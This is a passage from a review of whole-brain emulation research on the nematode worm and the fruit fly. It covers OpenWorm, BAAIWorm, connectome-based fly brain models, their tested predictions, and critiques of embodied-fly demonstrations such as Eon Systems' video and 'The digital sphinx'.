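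OpenWorm, an open-source project launched in 2011, aimed to avoid this by building the animal from the bottom up, from the ion channels in each cell to the muscles and the fluid around the body. But electrical recordings existed for only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the team had to borrow values from other species. Haspel and colleagues, who admire the project, conclude that "data was the limiting factor all along". The simulated worm can crawl, but in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, its neurons send commands to the body without receiving any sensory feedback. OpenWorm also produced cell models, a simulated body and software that others have reused.

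BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, builds on those parts and simulates how the brain, body and surroundings affect one another. It models 136 of the worm's 302 neurons in fine detail, with up to 14 types of ion channel each. The team checked five of these neurons against electrical recordings from living cells and set the rest by analogy with neurons of similar function. They then adjusted the synapses until the activity of pairs of simulated neurons was about as correlated as in recordings of real worms. The mean squared error was 0.076, so a typical correlation, on a scale from −1 to 1, was off by about 0.28.

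The resulting worm zigzags realistically towards a simulated attractant but does nothing else. Zanichelli and colleagues list other behaviours among the remaining challenges. The simulated worm does not lay eggs, sleep or learn, whereas real worms can learn, for example, to approach a smell they have encountered with food.

By the definitions used for brain emulation, BAAIWorm is closer to a simulation than an emulation. Its synapses could take any signs and strengths that reproduced the recorded correlations, and many different settings can do that, as the two-neuron example suggests. When Zhao and colleagues removed the synapses, the simulated worm stopped moving forwards properly. This shows that the model needs connections, but they would have to test a rewired control to show that it needs the worm's own wiring.

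A third approach uses only recordings of neural activity, without modeling the underlying biology. Simeon and colleagues (2024) pooled data from 284 worms and trained artificial networks to predict each worm's neural activity over the next few moments. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the predictions stay accurate for roughly 20 steps of 0.7 seconds each. Extending that to 180 steps, or about two minutes, would require recordings from about 8,400 worms if the current trend continues.

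### The proposal to perturb every neuron

Haspel and 36 co-authors argue that the missing measurements can now be made. They propose to stimulate the worm's neurons one at a time and in combination, record all the others, and work out how each neuron's output depends on its inputs. They would build the simulation from these relationships and place it in a simulated body.

Stimulation matters because recording alone can't separate the effects of neurons that are always active together. If two such neurons both affect a third, an observer can estimate their combined effect but not how much each contributes. Activating them independently lets researchers measure each contribution. In a simulated network of 100 neurons, Haspel and colleagues found that adding stimulation reduced the prediction error far more than recording for longer.

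They estimate the recording time as

T = c² × K × Δt

where *K* is the number of parameters needed to describe one neuron, Δt is the 10 seconds or so of recording that each parameter requires, and *c* is a penalty for how unevenly the experiment samples the possible inputs. With *K* = 10,000 and *c* = 3, the total is 900,000 seconds, or 250 hours. (The paper gives 250 days, which is a slip.) That is only about three times as much as Randi and colleagues could have recorded from 113 worms at up to 40 minutes each.

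The weak point is *K*, which Haspel and colleagues admit nobody knows. They suggest a range from 1,000 to 100,000, which corresponds to 25 to 2,500 hours. The formula also assumes a simpler kind of neuron than the worm has.

The proposed method needs many more animals than the formula implies. To avoid aiming a laser at individual cells, the researchers would breed worms in which each neuron has a 1-in-150 chance of being light-sensitive. The worms would average two such neurons and about two testable pairs each. There are some 45,000 pairs, so testing each one once would take about 22,500 worms. Haspel has estimated that the whole project would need 100,000 to 200,000 worms, up to ten years and tens of millions of dollars, comparable to the original budget of the Harvard-led mouse project. That many worms would allow four to nine tests of each pair. His estimate seems a more realistic basis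 for planning than 250 hours.

Researchers would also map the wiring and molecules of some of the worms. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* argues for collecting all the data from the same animals, since the existing datasets come from different worms and are hard to combine. The larger goal would be to predict how a neuron behaves from its shape and proteins. Haspel and colleagues accept that nobody could characterise a human cortical neuron by stimulating all of its roughly 10,000 inputs. They hope that rules learned in the worm will carry over to brains where researchers have only a map. That is the main uncertainty in the plan, because worm neurons differ so much from mammalian ones.

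Even if Haspel and colleagues achieved all their goals, their worm emulation would not cover learning, which they exclude because it takes longer than their minutes-long recordings. The emulation therefore could not pass the test that Sandberg and Bostrom proposed for insects, in which the copy has to retain what the animal learned before scanning.

### What forty years of delay implies

The worm is good evidence against assuming that an emulation will arrive as soon as a connectome does. Its wiring was mapped decades ago, but the measurements needed to emulate it are still incomplete. The problem will be worse in larger brains, because light penetrates less than a millimetre into tissue, so the microscopes that work in a worm cannot reach most of a mouse's neurons.

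The worm's history is weaker evidence that emulation is extremely hard, because the decisive experiments were impossible for most of those forty years. Researchers first controlled worm neurons with light in 2005. The sensitive indicators that made whole-brain recording practical arrived between 2013 and 2015, and a reliable colour code for telling the neurons apart came in 2021.

No one has tried very hard to emulate the worm, either. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation in any species. OpenWorm was a decentralised group of academics. Nemaload, an MIT project that planned to stimulate living worms thousands of times, ended in 2012, about a year after it began. Its founder, David Dalrymple, had written in 2011 that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020. His forecast is a reason to be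 cautious about insiders' timelines, though it failed partly because the work stopped. As of September 2025, the worm had no focused research organisation of its own (a body designed for projects that need many kinds of specialist working together), and Haspel and colleagues had not published a funding plan.

How much weight the delay deserves depends heavily on the year from which we count. Laplace's rule of succession, a crude formula for events that have not happened yet, gives a chance of *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1) that an event will happen in the next *m* years after *n* years without it. The chance of a faithful worm emulation within ten years is about 20 per cent if we count from the 1986 map, and about 45 per cent if we count from 2015, when the recording tools were ready. Neither figure accounts for funding, which probably matters more than how many years have passed.

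The worm's behaviour may also be unusually hard to predict from its wiring. Randi and colleagues suggest that signalling by diffusion suits a very small body and might be slower or weaker in a large brain. If so, a connectome should explain more of a fly's behaviour than of a worm's, even though the fly has several hundred times as many neurons.

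## The fruit fly: what a brain model predicts from wiring alone

A fly's simple reactions, such as feeding and escape, seem easier to predict from wiring than a worm's behaviour. The best evidence comes from Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. They gave every neuron in the FlyWire map the same simple physiology, and most of the model's predictions that they tested in living flies were right. Later models show which parts of this success depend on the wiring, and which circuits can't be modelled accurately without further measurements.

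### One equation for every neuron

The model has 127,400 neurons, which was the number proofread at the time. Each is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron that obeys two equations:

τ<sub>m</sub> dv/dt = v<sub>0</sub> − v + g

τ<sub>s</sub> dg/dt = −g

Here *v* is the neuron's voltage and *v*<sub>0</sub> is its resting value of −52 millivolts. The variable *g* is the input acting on the neuron at a given moment, which raises the voltage if positive and lowers it if negative. The constant τ<sub>m</sub> (20 milliseconds) sets how quickly the voltage leaks back to rest, and τ<sub>s</sub> (5 milliseconds) sets how quickly an input fades. When *v* passes −45 millivolts, the neuron fires a spike, drops back to its resting value and stays unresponsive for 2.2 milliseconds.

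The spike arrives at the neuron's targets 1.8 milliseconds later. If the neuron makes *n* synapses onto a target, the target's *g* changes by

Δg = s × n × w

where *s* is +1 for an excitatory neuron and −1 for an inhibitory one. The product *s* × *n* is the entry in the wiring matrix. The constant *w*, 0.275 millivolts, is the same for every synapse in the brain.

These numbers make a single synapse very weak. Solving the equations shows that one spike arriving through *n* synapses raises a resting neuron's voltage by at most 0.043 × *n* millivolts. The neuron needs a rise of 7 millivolts to fire, so one spike can trigger another only if it arrives through at least about 160 synapses, and few connections are that large. A neuron usually fires because many spikes reach it close together. The average input reaches 7 millivolts when the number of synapses multiplied by the spikes per second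 through each is about 5,100, for example 51 synapses at 100 spikes per second.

Shiu and colleagues fitted only *w* and took the other values from earlier fly experiments and models. They chose *w* so that sugar-sensing neurons firing at 100 spikes per second drove a motor neuron called MN9 to about 80 per cent of its maximum firing rate. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the fly's extendable mouthpart. All neurons in the model are silent until the modeller stimulates some of them.

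### Predictions tested in living flies

Biologists can breed flies in which light switches one chosen type of neuron on or off. They can then stimulate or silence the same type of neuron in the model and check whether the fly lifts its proboscis when the model's MN9 fires.

The sugar circuit was a natural starting point because earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger feeding. The model predicted that all ten would respond to sugar and that eight could activate MN9. It did less well at identifying which neurons the fly needs for the reaction, finding three of the five known cases by Shiu and colleagues' test. Sugar activated MN9 in every simulation with the real connection strengths, but in only one of 100 simulations when they shuffled those strengths.

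The model also made a new prediction about taste neurons identified by the receptor Ir94e, which biologists had linked to attraction to mild salt. In the model, these neurons inhibited MN9, but too weakly to cancel a strong sugar signal. As predicted, activating them in living flies suppressed the response to dilute sugar but did not stop the response to concentrated sugar. Bitter-sensing neurons blocked both responses, also as predicted.

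Grooming was a more independent test of the model, because Shiu and colleagues had set *w* using the feeding circuit. Stimulating 147 touch-sensitive antennal neurons in the model activated the main types of neuron already known to control antennal grooming. Two groups of these touch neurons connect directly to the same cell in the grooming circuit, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate the cell strongly, and recordings confirmed this. In the model, three inhibitory neurons cancel the second group's signal, which the direct synapse counts don't show.

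Others have since used the model to study other circuits. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a companion study by Sapkal and colleagues (2024), which used it to identify the separate mechanisms that walking flies use to stop in different situations. Shiu now works at Eon Systems, a company that has connected a version of the model to a simulated body.

### What an accuracy of 91 per cent means

Accounts of the model give its accuracy as either 91 or 95 per cent, and both figures are right. Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91 per cent matched the experiments. The 95 per cent comes from a screen of 106 types of neuron in the feeding region, where they activated each type and checked whether the proboscis lifted.

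| | Proboscis lifted | Did not lift |
|---|---|---|
| **Model predicted lifting** | 10 | 1 |
| **Model predicted no lifting** | 4 | 91 |

The screen makes the model look better than it is, since most types do nothing to the proboscis. Answering "no" every time would have been right for 92 of the 106 types, or 87 per cent. More impressively, 10 of the 11 types the model picked out did lift the proboscis, when only 14 of the 106 do. Excluding the screen, the model's remaining predictions were 84 per cent accurate, which is probably the best single figure to quote.

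This success is also hard to compare with the worm model's failure to predict the strength of neurons' responses. The fly predictions mostly answered yes-or-no questions about strong pathways with known inputs and outputs. Shiu and colleagues do not expect the model's absolute firing rates to be accurate, so it might also do badly at predicting how strongly thousands of pairs of neurons affect each other.

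The predictions stay fairly accurate when the modeller changes *w*. Raising or lowering it by 30 per cent, with some adjustment of the sensory input, left accuracy at 85 to 88 per cent. The predictions depend more on which connections excite and which inhibit. If the modeller makes the transmitter glutamate excite neurons instead of inhibiting them, bitter taste no longer suppresses feeding in the model, and the false-positive rate in the screen rises from 1 to 16 per cent.

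In *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, Asis (2026) rebuilt the model without connections of fewer than five synapses and with the signs of 44 neurons reversed. This version reproduced eight of 13 published results fully and three partly. It failed to reproduce the other two, one probably because dropping small connections weakens the response to small amounts of sugar. With the original connections and signs, the model reproduced four of the five results he checked.

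The wiring diagram omits background activity and neuropeptides, which seems to explain the errors in the original study. One neuron the model got wrong, Phantom, triggers feeding in real flies although it is inhibitory. It probably does this by silencing another inhibitory neuron, but every neuron in the model starts silent, so Phantom has nothing to silence. The model also got Usnea wrong. This neuron seems to need neuropeptides, since blocking their production in it had the same effect on feeding as silencing it.

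### Training the missing physiology

To see motion, a brain must compare what is in view now with what was there a moment ago, so the exact timing of each neuron matters. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues therefore kept the wiring fixed in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024) and used machine learning to find the unmeasured physiology. Their network, which Dhiman later rewired, has 64 types of neuron. Many neurons in this part of the brain don't spike, so the model gives them smoothly varying voltages.

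All neurons of one type share a time constant and a resting voltage, and each pair of connected types shares one value for the strength of a synapse. The network therefore has 1.5 million connections but only 734 numbers to train. Lappalainen and colleagues trained it on film clips to estimate how each part of the image was moving. A second, smaller network decoded the answer from the fly network's activity. It received only one instant of that activity at a time, so the fly network had to detect the motion.

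They repeated the training 50 times and compared the ten best networks with recordings from 26 earlier studies, none of which they had used in training. For all 32 cell types known to respond more to light or to dark, the typical prediction across the networks was right. The networks also reproduced the fly's two families of motion detector, T4 and T5, including the direction that each subtype prefers. Networks with the real wiring but random physiology still predicted light and dark preferences accurately, but predicted direction poorly. Training without detailed wiring also gave worse predictions.

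But good performance on the task did not guarantee the right mechanism. In real flies, a subtype called T4c responds to upward motion. Some of the 50 networks reproduced this, with an average task error of 5.297. In others T4c preferred downward motion, and their average error was 5.316, less than half a per cent higher. These networks had also swapped the preferences of two input neurons, so that the one that should respond to light responded to dark and the other did the reverse. Liu cites this result as a warning that a task score alone cannot identify a mechanism. By the definitions used for brain emulation, the networks with reversed preferences are simulations of the fly's motion detection whose internal causes are wrong.

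A small amount of recording can settle such cases. Measuring T4c's preferred direction was enough to rule out the backwards networks, and the remaining networks also predicted both input neurons correctly. How much recording a larger brain would need probably depends on how sparsely its neurons connect. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this with artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, giving a second network the first one's connections but not their strengths. When neurons had 10 per cent of the possible connections, the copy's activity correlated with the original's at 0.85. At 80 per cent, the correlation fell to 0.38. Brains are sparsely connected, so this is encouraging for the method, provided researchers know which task a circuit performs.

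### Fifteen pathways in another fly

*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, October 2026) tried the opposite approach and trained nothing. It applied the parameters of Shiu and colleagues, including *w*, unchanged to BANC, the map of another female fly's brain and nerve cord. The model has 172,433 neurons, more than the 155,916 counted in the map, partly because it includes 6,404 cells labelled as glia or other non-neurons.

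The researchers first ran the network without a body and stimulated 15 pathways whose role in behaviour biologists already know. They set three criteria for success beforehand. Stimulating a pathway had to change its target's activity by a set amount, the effect had to fall by more than half in a rewired control, and the response had to match the one they had specified for the animal's behaviour. Seven of the 15 pathways met all three criteria.

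| Result | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Passed (7) | Sugar activating MN9; bitter taste suppressing it; LPLC2 neurons, which detect approaching objects, triggering the escape neuron; LPLC2 and LC4 together doing the same; two steering pathways (DNa02 and PFL3); front-leg grooming |
| Passed only under altered conditions, or unclear (4) | The escape neuron driving the jump muscle; a third steering pathway (DNa01); forward walking; backward walking |
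| Failed (4) | Sugar sensed by the legs; LC4 alone at the standard stimulation rate; retreat from a visual threat; a visual pathway used in courtship |

The escape pathway is the clearest example of what the map leaves out. A looming object activates the giant fibre, a large neuron whose spike makes the fly jump. In the model, the giant fibre fired correctly, but the jump muscle's motor neuron did not respond, because only 13 chemical synapses connect them, counting both sides of the body. In real flies, an electrical synapse also connects them, but the map does not record it. When Minnick and colleagues added a connection equivalent to 104 chemical synapses on each side, the motor neuron began to respond. With 208, it fired once for every giant fibre spike, as the equations predict for any connection above about 160.

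The two steering results are weaker than a "pass" suggests. Activating DNa02 on one side of a real fly shortens the strides of the legs on that side, which turns the fly towards it. In the model, activating DNa02 increased the drive to those legs. Minnick and colleagues had counted a stronger drive on the stimulated side as success, but in the simulated body this lengthens the strides and turns the fly away. As with Phantom, a neuron that works by reducing activity cannot do so in a silent network. When the researchers gave every neuron a background input of 2 spikes per second, DNa02 did reduce the drive on its own side, though by slightly less than their threshold. Five of the 15 pathways passed if we count only those that would move the animal the right way.

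However, the same background activity of 2 spikes per second made the feeding response to sugar too weak to pass. Even without background activity, MN9 fired at only 1.9 spikes per second when the sugar neurons fired at 200, and not at all when they fired at 100, the rate that Shiu and colleagues had used to set *w*. BANC assigns fewer of its synapses to identified neurons than FlyWire does, so the same *w* probably gives a weaker network. Avoiding any tuning makes the test fairer but leaves differences between the maps uncorrected.

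### The 2 per cent rule

Minnick and colleagues found that every tested pathway supplying at least 2 per cent of an identified target neuron's input synapses could activate that neuron at some stimulation rate. LPLC2 supplies 6.5 per cent of the giant fibre's input and drove it at 45 spikes per second. LC4 supplies 2.2 per cent and needed stimulation at 80 spikes per second or more, twice the standard rate. The seven pathways that supplied 0.03 per cent or less had no effect.

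If the rule holds in real flies, anyone could tell from a connectome, without running a simulation, which pathways are likely to work. But it rests on very few target neurons, mainly MN9 and the giant fibre, and almost no tested connections lie between 0.03 and 2 per cent. The connection from the giant fibre to the jump muscle's motor neuron, at 0.5 per cent, is the exception, and it failed.

The equations also suggest that a neuron's response in the model depends on the number of synapses multiplied by how often they fire, and that share of input is only a proxy for this. Each MN9 cell receives about 2,300 synapses, so 2 per cent is 46 synapses, and each would have to carry about 110 spikes per second to deliver the 5,100 per second needed. A neuron with ten times as many inputs would respond to a much smaller share. The jump muscle's motor neuron fits this account, since an added connection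 of 52 synapses per side was apparently too weak to drive it, even though that is about 4 per cent of its input.

Minnick and colleagues accept that the boundary depends on the model's settings. They predict that in living flies, a pathway supplying a few per cent of its target's input should work and one supplying a hundredth of that should fail. This prediction is fairly easy to satisfy, and tests of pathways supplying between 0.1 and 2 per cent would be more informative.

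### Kenyon cells that never switch off

The model differs most from a real fly in its sense of smell. Smell signals pass from receptor neurons in the antennae to a relay called the antennal lobe, and from there to about 4,500 Kenyon cells in the mushroom body. In a real fly, 5 to 10 per cent of the Kenyon cells respond to a given smell, so different smells activate mostly different cells and the fly can learn about each separately. In the model, 68 per cent responded to either of two smells. Among the most active 5 per cent of cells, nine in ten were the same for both.

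Minnick and colleagues traced most of the problem to 105 neurons in the antennal lobe that release acetylcholine. In real flies, these neurons excite the next cells in the pathway largely through electrical synapses. The model lacks electrical synapses and treats all of these neurons' chemical synapses as fully excitatory, which creates a self-sustaining loop. After a burst of input, 67 per cent of the Kenyon cells kept firing with no smell present.

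Scaling the output of those 105 neurons to 0.15 of its original strength reduced the share of active Kenyon cells to 6 per cent. Minnick and colleagues had fixed the rule for choosing the factor in advance, but the rule's target came from recordings of real flies, so this version of the network has been tuned. Wrong signs also explain part of the problem. The software that predicts transmitters had classed a large inhibitory neuron, which normally suppresses Kenyon cells, as excitatory. Correcting this error reduced the active share only to 42 per cent.

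Asis found the same fault in his FlyWire model, which uses a different fly's map. Excitatory neurons in the antennal lobe made the responses to all smells nearly identical. He made 44 of these neurons inhibitory, which separated the smells but left only 0.7 per cent of Kenyon cells active. He then multiplied the strength of the Kenyon cells' inputs by eight. Two modellers using different maps had to correct the same small circuit, so the fault probably comes from inferring neurons' effects directly from their chemical synapses rather than from either map.

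### Finding a smell in a simulated body

Minnick and colleagues then connected the original network, without the smell correction, to a simulated fly body and placed it in nine arenas with 32 odour sources, which stood in for food. Most of the sources were behind walls. Twenty simulated flies, which differed in their random inputs and starting conditions, walked through every arena.

| Condition | Sources reached, of 32 |
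|---|---|
| Real wiring | 30.25 (95%) |
| Rewired control | 5.80 (18%) |
| Real wiring, mushroom body removed | 3.45 (11%) |
| Random walk at the same speed | 2.20 (7%) |

In another test they recorded the leg commands from each run, turned the fly's starting direction by 30 degrees and replayed the commands with its senses disconnected. The fly reached 2 per cent of an arena's sources on average during the replays, compared with 94 per cent from the same rotated start with its senses working. So the fly was steering by what it sensed rather than following a lucky path.

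How much of the steering the brain did is another matter, because a hand-written rule computes every turn towards a smell. The rule compares the odour on the fly's left and right and produces a number *e* between −1 and 1. It then multiplies the strides of the legs on the stronger-smelling side by

1 − 0.8 × |e| × v

with a minimum of 0.3. Shorter strides on one side turn the fly towards that side. The size of *e* is close to 1 once the two sides differ by half a per cent, so the rule itself has a very sharp nose. The network supplies only *v*, which Minnick and colleagues call the valence: the activity of mushroom-body neurons that promote approach, minus the activity of those that promote avoidance, scaled to a convenient range.

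With the real wiring, *v* was about 1.41, which cut the strides to the minimum and turned the fly sharply towards the smell. With the rewired network, *v* was 0.11, and the strides shortened by at most 9 per cent. The gap between 95 and 18 per cent therefore comes mostly from the size of *v*. When Minnick and colleagues fixed *v* at 1.44 by hand in an arena with three sources, flies without a mushroom body reached all three. Even rewired flies reached 2.55 on average. The mushroom body's total output also barely changed from one run to the next, so a constant could have replaced the brain's contribution to these turns.

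The real wiring still carried strong activity from the nose through several layers of neurons to the right outputs, which the rewired network could not do. But the rewiring shuffled partners across the entire brain and nerve cord, so it destroyed the route from the nose to the mushroom body along with the finer detail. A control that shuffled connections only within each region would show whether the detail matters. The parameters may also favour the real wiring, since Shiu and colleagues had set *w* with an intact brain. Liu warns about this kind of advantage.

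Minnick and colleagues acknowledge these limits, writing that restoring *v* does not show that the connectome computes the turn. Their tests of single pathways don't depend on the odour rule, so they are better evidence about the wiring than the more striking 95 per cent figure.

### Learning to avoid a smell

A fly that receives a shock with a smell learns to avoid the smell. Dopamine weakens the synapses from active Kenyon cells onto neurons that promote approach. Minnick and colleagues added this form of plasticity to the embodied model and delivered the dopamine signal themselves. After six training episodes, *v* had fallen from 1.41 to −0.33. The same steering rule then turned the simulated flies away from the smell, and none of the 20 reached its source.

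At first, however, flies that received the dopamine signal without any smell avoided the source just as strongly, so the avoidance did not come from learning about the smell. Most of their Kenyon cells were firing all the time, which weakened their synapses with or without the smell. When Minnick and colleagues used the corrected network, with one class of synapse scaled to 0.15, only flies trained with the smell learned to avoid it. All 20 flies that had received dopamine alone still reached the source.

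The body's input rule activates every smell receptor at once, so the embodied flies never had to tell one smell from another. Even in the corrected network, this rule made 68 per cent of Kenyon cells fire while the fly was smelling the source. The learning was associative because only 12 per cent fired without the smell. Asis tested the ability to distinguish smells in a model without a body. Pairing one smell with punishment reduced the response of approach neurons to it from 11.3 to 0.3 spikes per second, while their response to a second smell changed little. The result depended on his corrections, and multiplying the Kenyon cells' inputs by six instead of eight roughly halved the effect.

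In both studies, the modellers wrote the learning rule and the network learned after the mapping. That is easier than passing Sandberg and Bostrom's test for an emulated insect, which requires the emulation to have a memory the insect formed before the scan.

### Why flies suit this method

Shiu and colleagues built their model from one fly's wiring and tested its predictions on other flies. This could work only if the relevant wiring is stereotyped, meaning much the same in every fly. Flies extend the proboscis to sugar and jump away from looming objects without learning to, so development must build most of the necessary connections.

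Stereotyped wiring also lets modellers reuse measurements. The fly's visual system repeats nearly the same circuit behind each of the 700 to 900 facets of its eye. Lappalainen and colleagues could therefore assemble their network from partial reconstructions, copy the circuit 721 times and give each cell type a single set of parameters. When they instead lumped all excitatory types together and all inhibitory types together, the trained networks predicted activity no better than networks with random physiology.

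There is also direct evidence of similarity between animals. *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?* compares the leg circuits of two male flies. In both, neurons that excite one muscle tend to inhibit the opposing muscle. The strength of this arrangement varies across legs and joints, and this variation correlated at 0.82 between the two flies. None of the rewired networks had this arrangement.

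Some parts of the fly's brain are less regular. Liu notes that the connections that carry smells to the Kenyon cells are largely random, and shuffling them made no clear difference to learning in 99 per cent of the physiological settings he tried. A map of one fly's brain can therefore show how the mushroom body works in general, but the Kenyon cells that represent a particular smell, and what the fly has learned about that smell, will differ from fly to fly.

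Errors in the maps can also look like differences between flies. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) reports that two reconstructions of the fly's internal compass can differ as much as the compasses of two flies do, and enough to break a trained model of the circuit. In the mushroom body, for example, a Kenyon cell has about 37 outgoing connections in BANC and about 200 in an earlier map, mostly because the software detected synapses differently.

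## Simulated bodies and the tests that separate wiring from training

Connecting a brain model to a simulated body lets anyone see what the model does. But the software that moves the body can produce lifelike movement with very little input from the brain model, so the connectome may contribute almost nothing to a convincing video. The best-known case is the fly that Eon Systems showed in March 2026. A deliberately absurd reply used a worm's connectome in a walking fly's body, which made the problem hard to ignore. Other researchers have developed fairer tests of whether the wiring matters.

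### The Eon Systems fly

A video from Eon, a San Francisco start-up, shows a simulated fly walking across a sandy arena towards slices of banana. It stops to clean its antennae when dust settles on them, then reaches the food and eats. Next to it, dots in the shape of a fly's brain light up. Gizmodo's *Could This AI Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind Uploading?* quotes the co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross as saying "What you are seeing is not an animation". A couple of days later, according to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a detailed critique, the chief executive Michael Andregg wrote "We've uploaded a fruit fly".

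The company's technical account is much more modest. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes an integration of parts that other groups had published. The brain is the model by Shiu and colleagues, with the visual network by Lappalainen and colleagues attached. The body is NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly with 87 joints, which its makers based on an X-ray scan of a real one. The parts run in a loop:

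1. An event in the virtual world activates chosen sensory neurons. Sugar on the legs or mouthparts activates taste neurons, and dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model calculates its response over 15 milliseconds.
3. Software reads a handful of the model's neurons and converts their activity into simple commands.
4. Controllers in the body carry out the commands for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again.

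| Neurons that Eon reads | Command to the body |
|---|---|
| DNa01 and DNa02 | Turn |
| oDN1 | Walk forwards |
| Antennal descending neurons | Groom the antennae |
| MN9 | Feed |

A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. About 15,000 neurons in the cord turn those signals into movements of each leg. Eon's fly replaces the nerve cord with controllers that had already learned to walk by imitating real flies. Eon compares its few descending neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake. The comparison is fair, but with this design the brain model never has to coordinate six legs.

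Steering shows how much a simulated fly's behavior can depend on the link between brain and body. Minnick and colleagues' model includes the nerve cord, and when they activated DNa02 on one side, their simulated fly turned the wrong way. Eon's programmers manually assigned DNa01 and DNa02 to turning. Their model leaves out the step from descending neuron to leg muscle, so an error in that step can't make their fly turn the wrong way.

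Eon Systems is open about most of this. Its programmers chose how strongly each stimulus activates the sensory neurons and how sharply a given amount of DNa02 activity turns the fly. Eon calls the visual activity somewhat "decorative" because it barely affects what the fly does. Approaching objects activate escape neurons in the brain model, but the body has no escape behaviour. The simulated fly has no hunger or hormones, and it cannot learn. The fifteen-millisecond interval may also be too long for some behaviours. Eon warns that the demonstration does not prove that structure alone can reproduce a fly's full range of behaviour.

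Gizmodo reported Eon's claim that its virtual neurons match the firing of real ones with 95 per cent accuracy. The figure appears to come from Shiu and colleagues' proboscis screen, which did not measure firing.

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) could replace the connectome and produce much the same video. NeuroMechFly had already done something very similar without a connectome. *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, from the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, adds that the controllers hide the brain model's mistakes by turning even a noisy, badly timed signal into a clean step. The arena also helps hide them, because it gives the fly one obvious thing to do at a time.

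The connectome does carry signals in the demonstration, from the sugar neurons to MN9 and from the touch neurons to the grooming neurons. But Shiu and colleagues had already published both results without a body, so the video adds almost no evidence about the connectome.

Andregg has defended the word "upload" by saying that uploading comes in levels. On that view, the model by Shiu and colleagues was a partial upload before Eon worked on it, and so was nearly any model that uses anatomical data. Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, conceded in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that it was not "a full blown copy of a fly" and said he would prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

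### The September 2026 demonstrations

Another wave of videos followed the publication of the male fly's connectome on 3 September. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) reports that within days hobbyists had connected it to Doom, Super Mario 64 and Minecraft, and one had tuned a simulated fly to strike Y-M-C-A poses in response to four tones. In the Doom project, each frame of the game stimulates sensory neurons, software maps the network's activity to the controls, and damage to the player stimulates two dopamine neurons. The Mario player jumps and repeatedly walks into walls. Its creator wrote that an AI model had produced all of the code, which suggests that such demonstrations now take little effort.

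Mineault reports that the Beat Saber demo's author says it is overtrained on a single track, fails on others and makes little use of what it sees. The demo has apparently learned one sequence of movements. Mineault considers a full loop from sensation to movement in an intact connectome a research problem that nobody has fully solved, though he was glad to see the public playing with real data.

*Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026), by a hobbyist, shows why the visual demos struggle. It documents a model of the male fly connectome that takes input from a webcam and drives a small walking machine. The non-spiking cells in the early stages of a fly's vision fall silent when modelled as leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. The cells that should carry visual signals into the central brain fired at 0.9 spikes per second whatever the image. The Doom and Mario projects forced extra current into the network to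 get around this, but still reported weak or silent responses further in.

*Fly Rig Anatomy* instead used ordinary computer vision software to calculate how the image moves, and fed the results directly to the fly's motion and looming detectors. With software doing the first three stages of vision, the later wiring worked better, and a looming object made the giant fibre, which commands escape, fire at 132 spikes per second.

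The same notes describe a loop in the smell circuit that switches on after any stimulus above about 7 millivolts and never switches off. About 410 cells then fire 400 times a second and keep the rest of the network active. This third fly's map seems to have the same fault that Minnick and colleagues found in BANC and Asis found in FlyWire. A brain lighting up on screen is therefore a poor reason to be impressed, since much of the activity may have nothing to do with the game.

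### A worm's connectome in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington released *The digital sphinx* (2026). They connected a simulated fly body to a model of the worm's 302 neurons. Signals from 148 sensors in the body, mostly tracking leg position and movement, went to the worm's 82 sensory neurons through random connections. These connections and the worm's own synapses stayed fixed. The researchers trained only a decoder, an artificial network that converts the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's legs. They rewarded it for matching the recorded joint movements of real flies.

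The simulated fly walks realistically, with natural joint angles and well-coordinated legs. A fly has more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total.

A small example shows why the decoder can manage this. Let θ be the fly's position in its stride, which runs from 0 to 360 degrees with each step. The leg sensors send this rhythm into the network, so the network's neurons follow it in some form. Suppose a leg muscle needs the command cos θ. Network A has two output neurons with activity sin θ and cos θ. Network B has different wiring, and its outputs are sin θ and (sin θ + cos θ). The decoder multiplies each output by a weight and adds the results:

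A: 0 × sin θ + 1 × cos θ = cos θ

B: −1 × sin θ + 1 × (sin θ + cos θ) = cos θ

Training finds the weights 0 and 1 for network A, and −1 and 1 for network B. The leg moves identically in both cases, so nobody could tell the networks apart from the movement. More generally, a flexible decoder can succeed with any network whose activity preserves enough information about the state of the body. Engineers use this in reservoir computing, where they leave a random network fixed and train only the decoder.

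The sphinx differs from Eon's design, because Eon chose its few output neurons by hand and passed their signals to existing controllers. One of the paper's reviewers at the journal eLife pointed out that Eon had released too little detail for anyone to build an exact counterpart. In both models, though, a trained component produces the gait. Srinivas Turaga, who helped build the fly vision model, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly the way Eon did it might produce a walking fly.

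The reviewers of *The digital sphinx* liked the warning but wanted more evidence for it. Brunton and colleagues had written that a randomly connected network would work equally well, but they had not tested one. The first reviewer asked them to run the model with a shuffled connectome, a random network or some simpler source of activity. Two others noted that worms crawl by bending rhythmically, so the worm's wiring might supply a rhythm that is useful for walking. If so, the same result could be much harder to get with a behaviour such as visual navigation.

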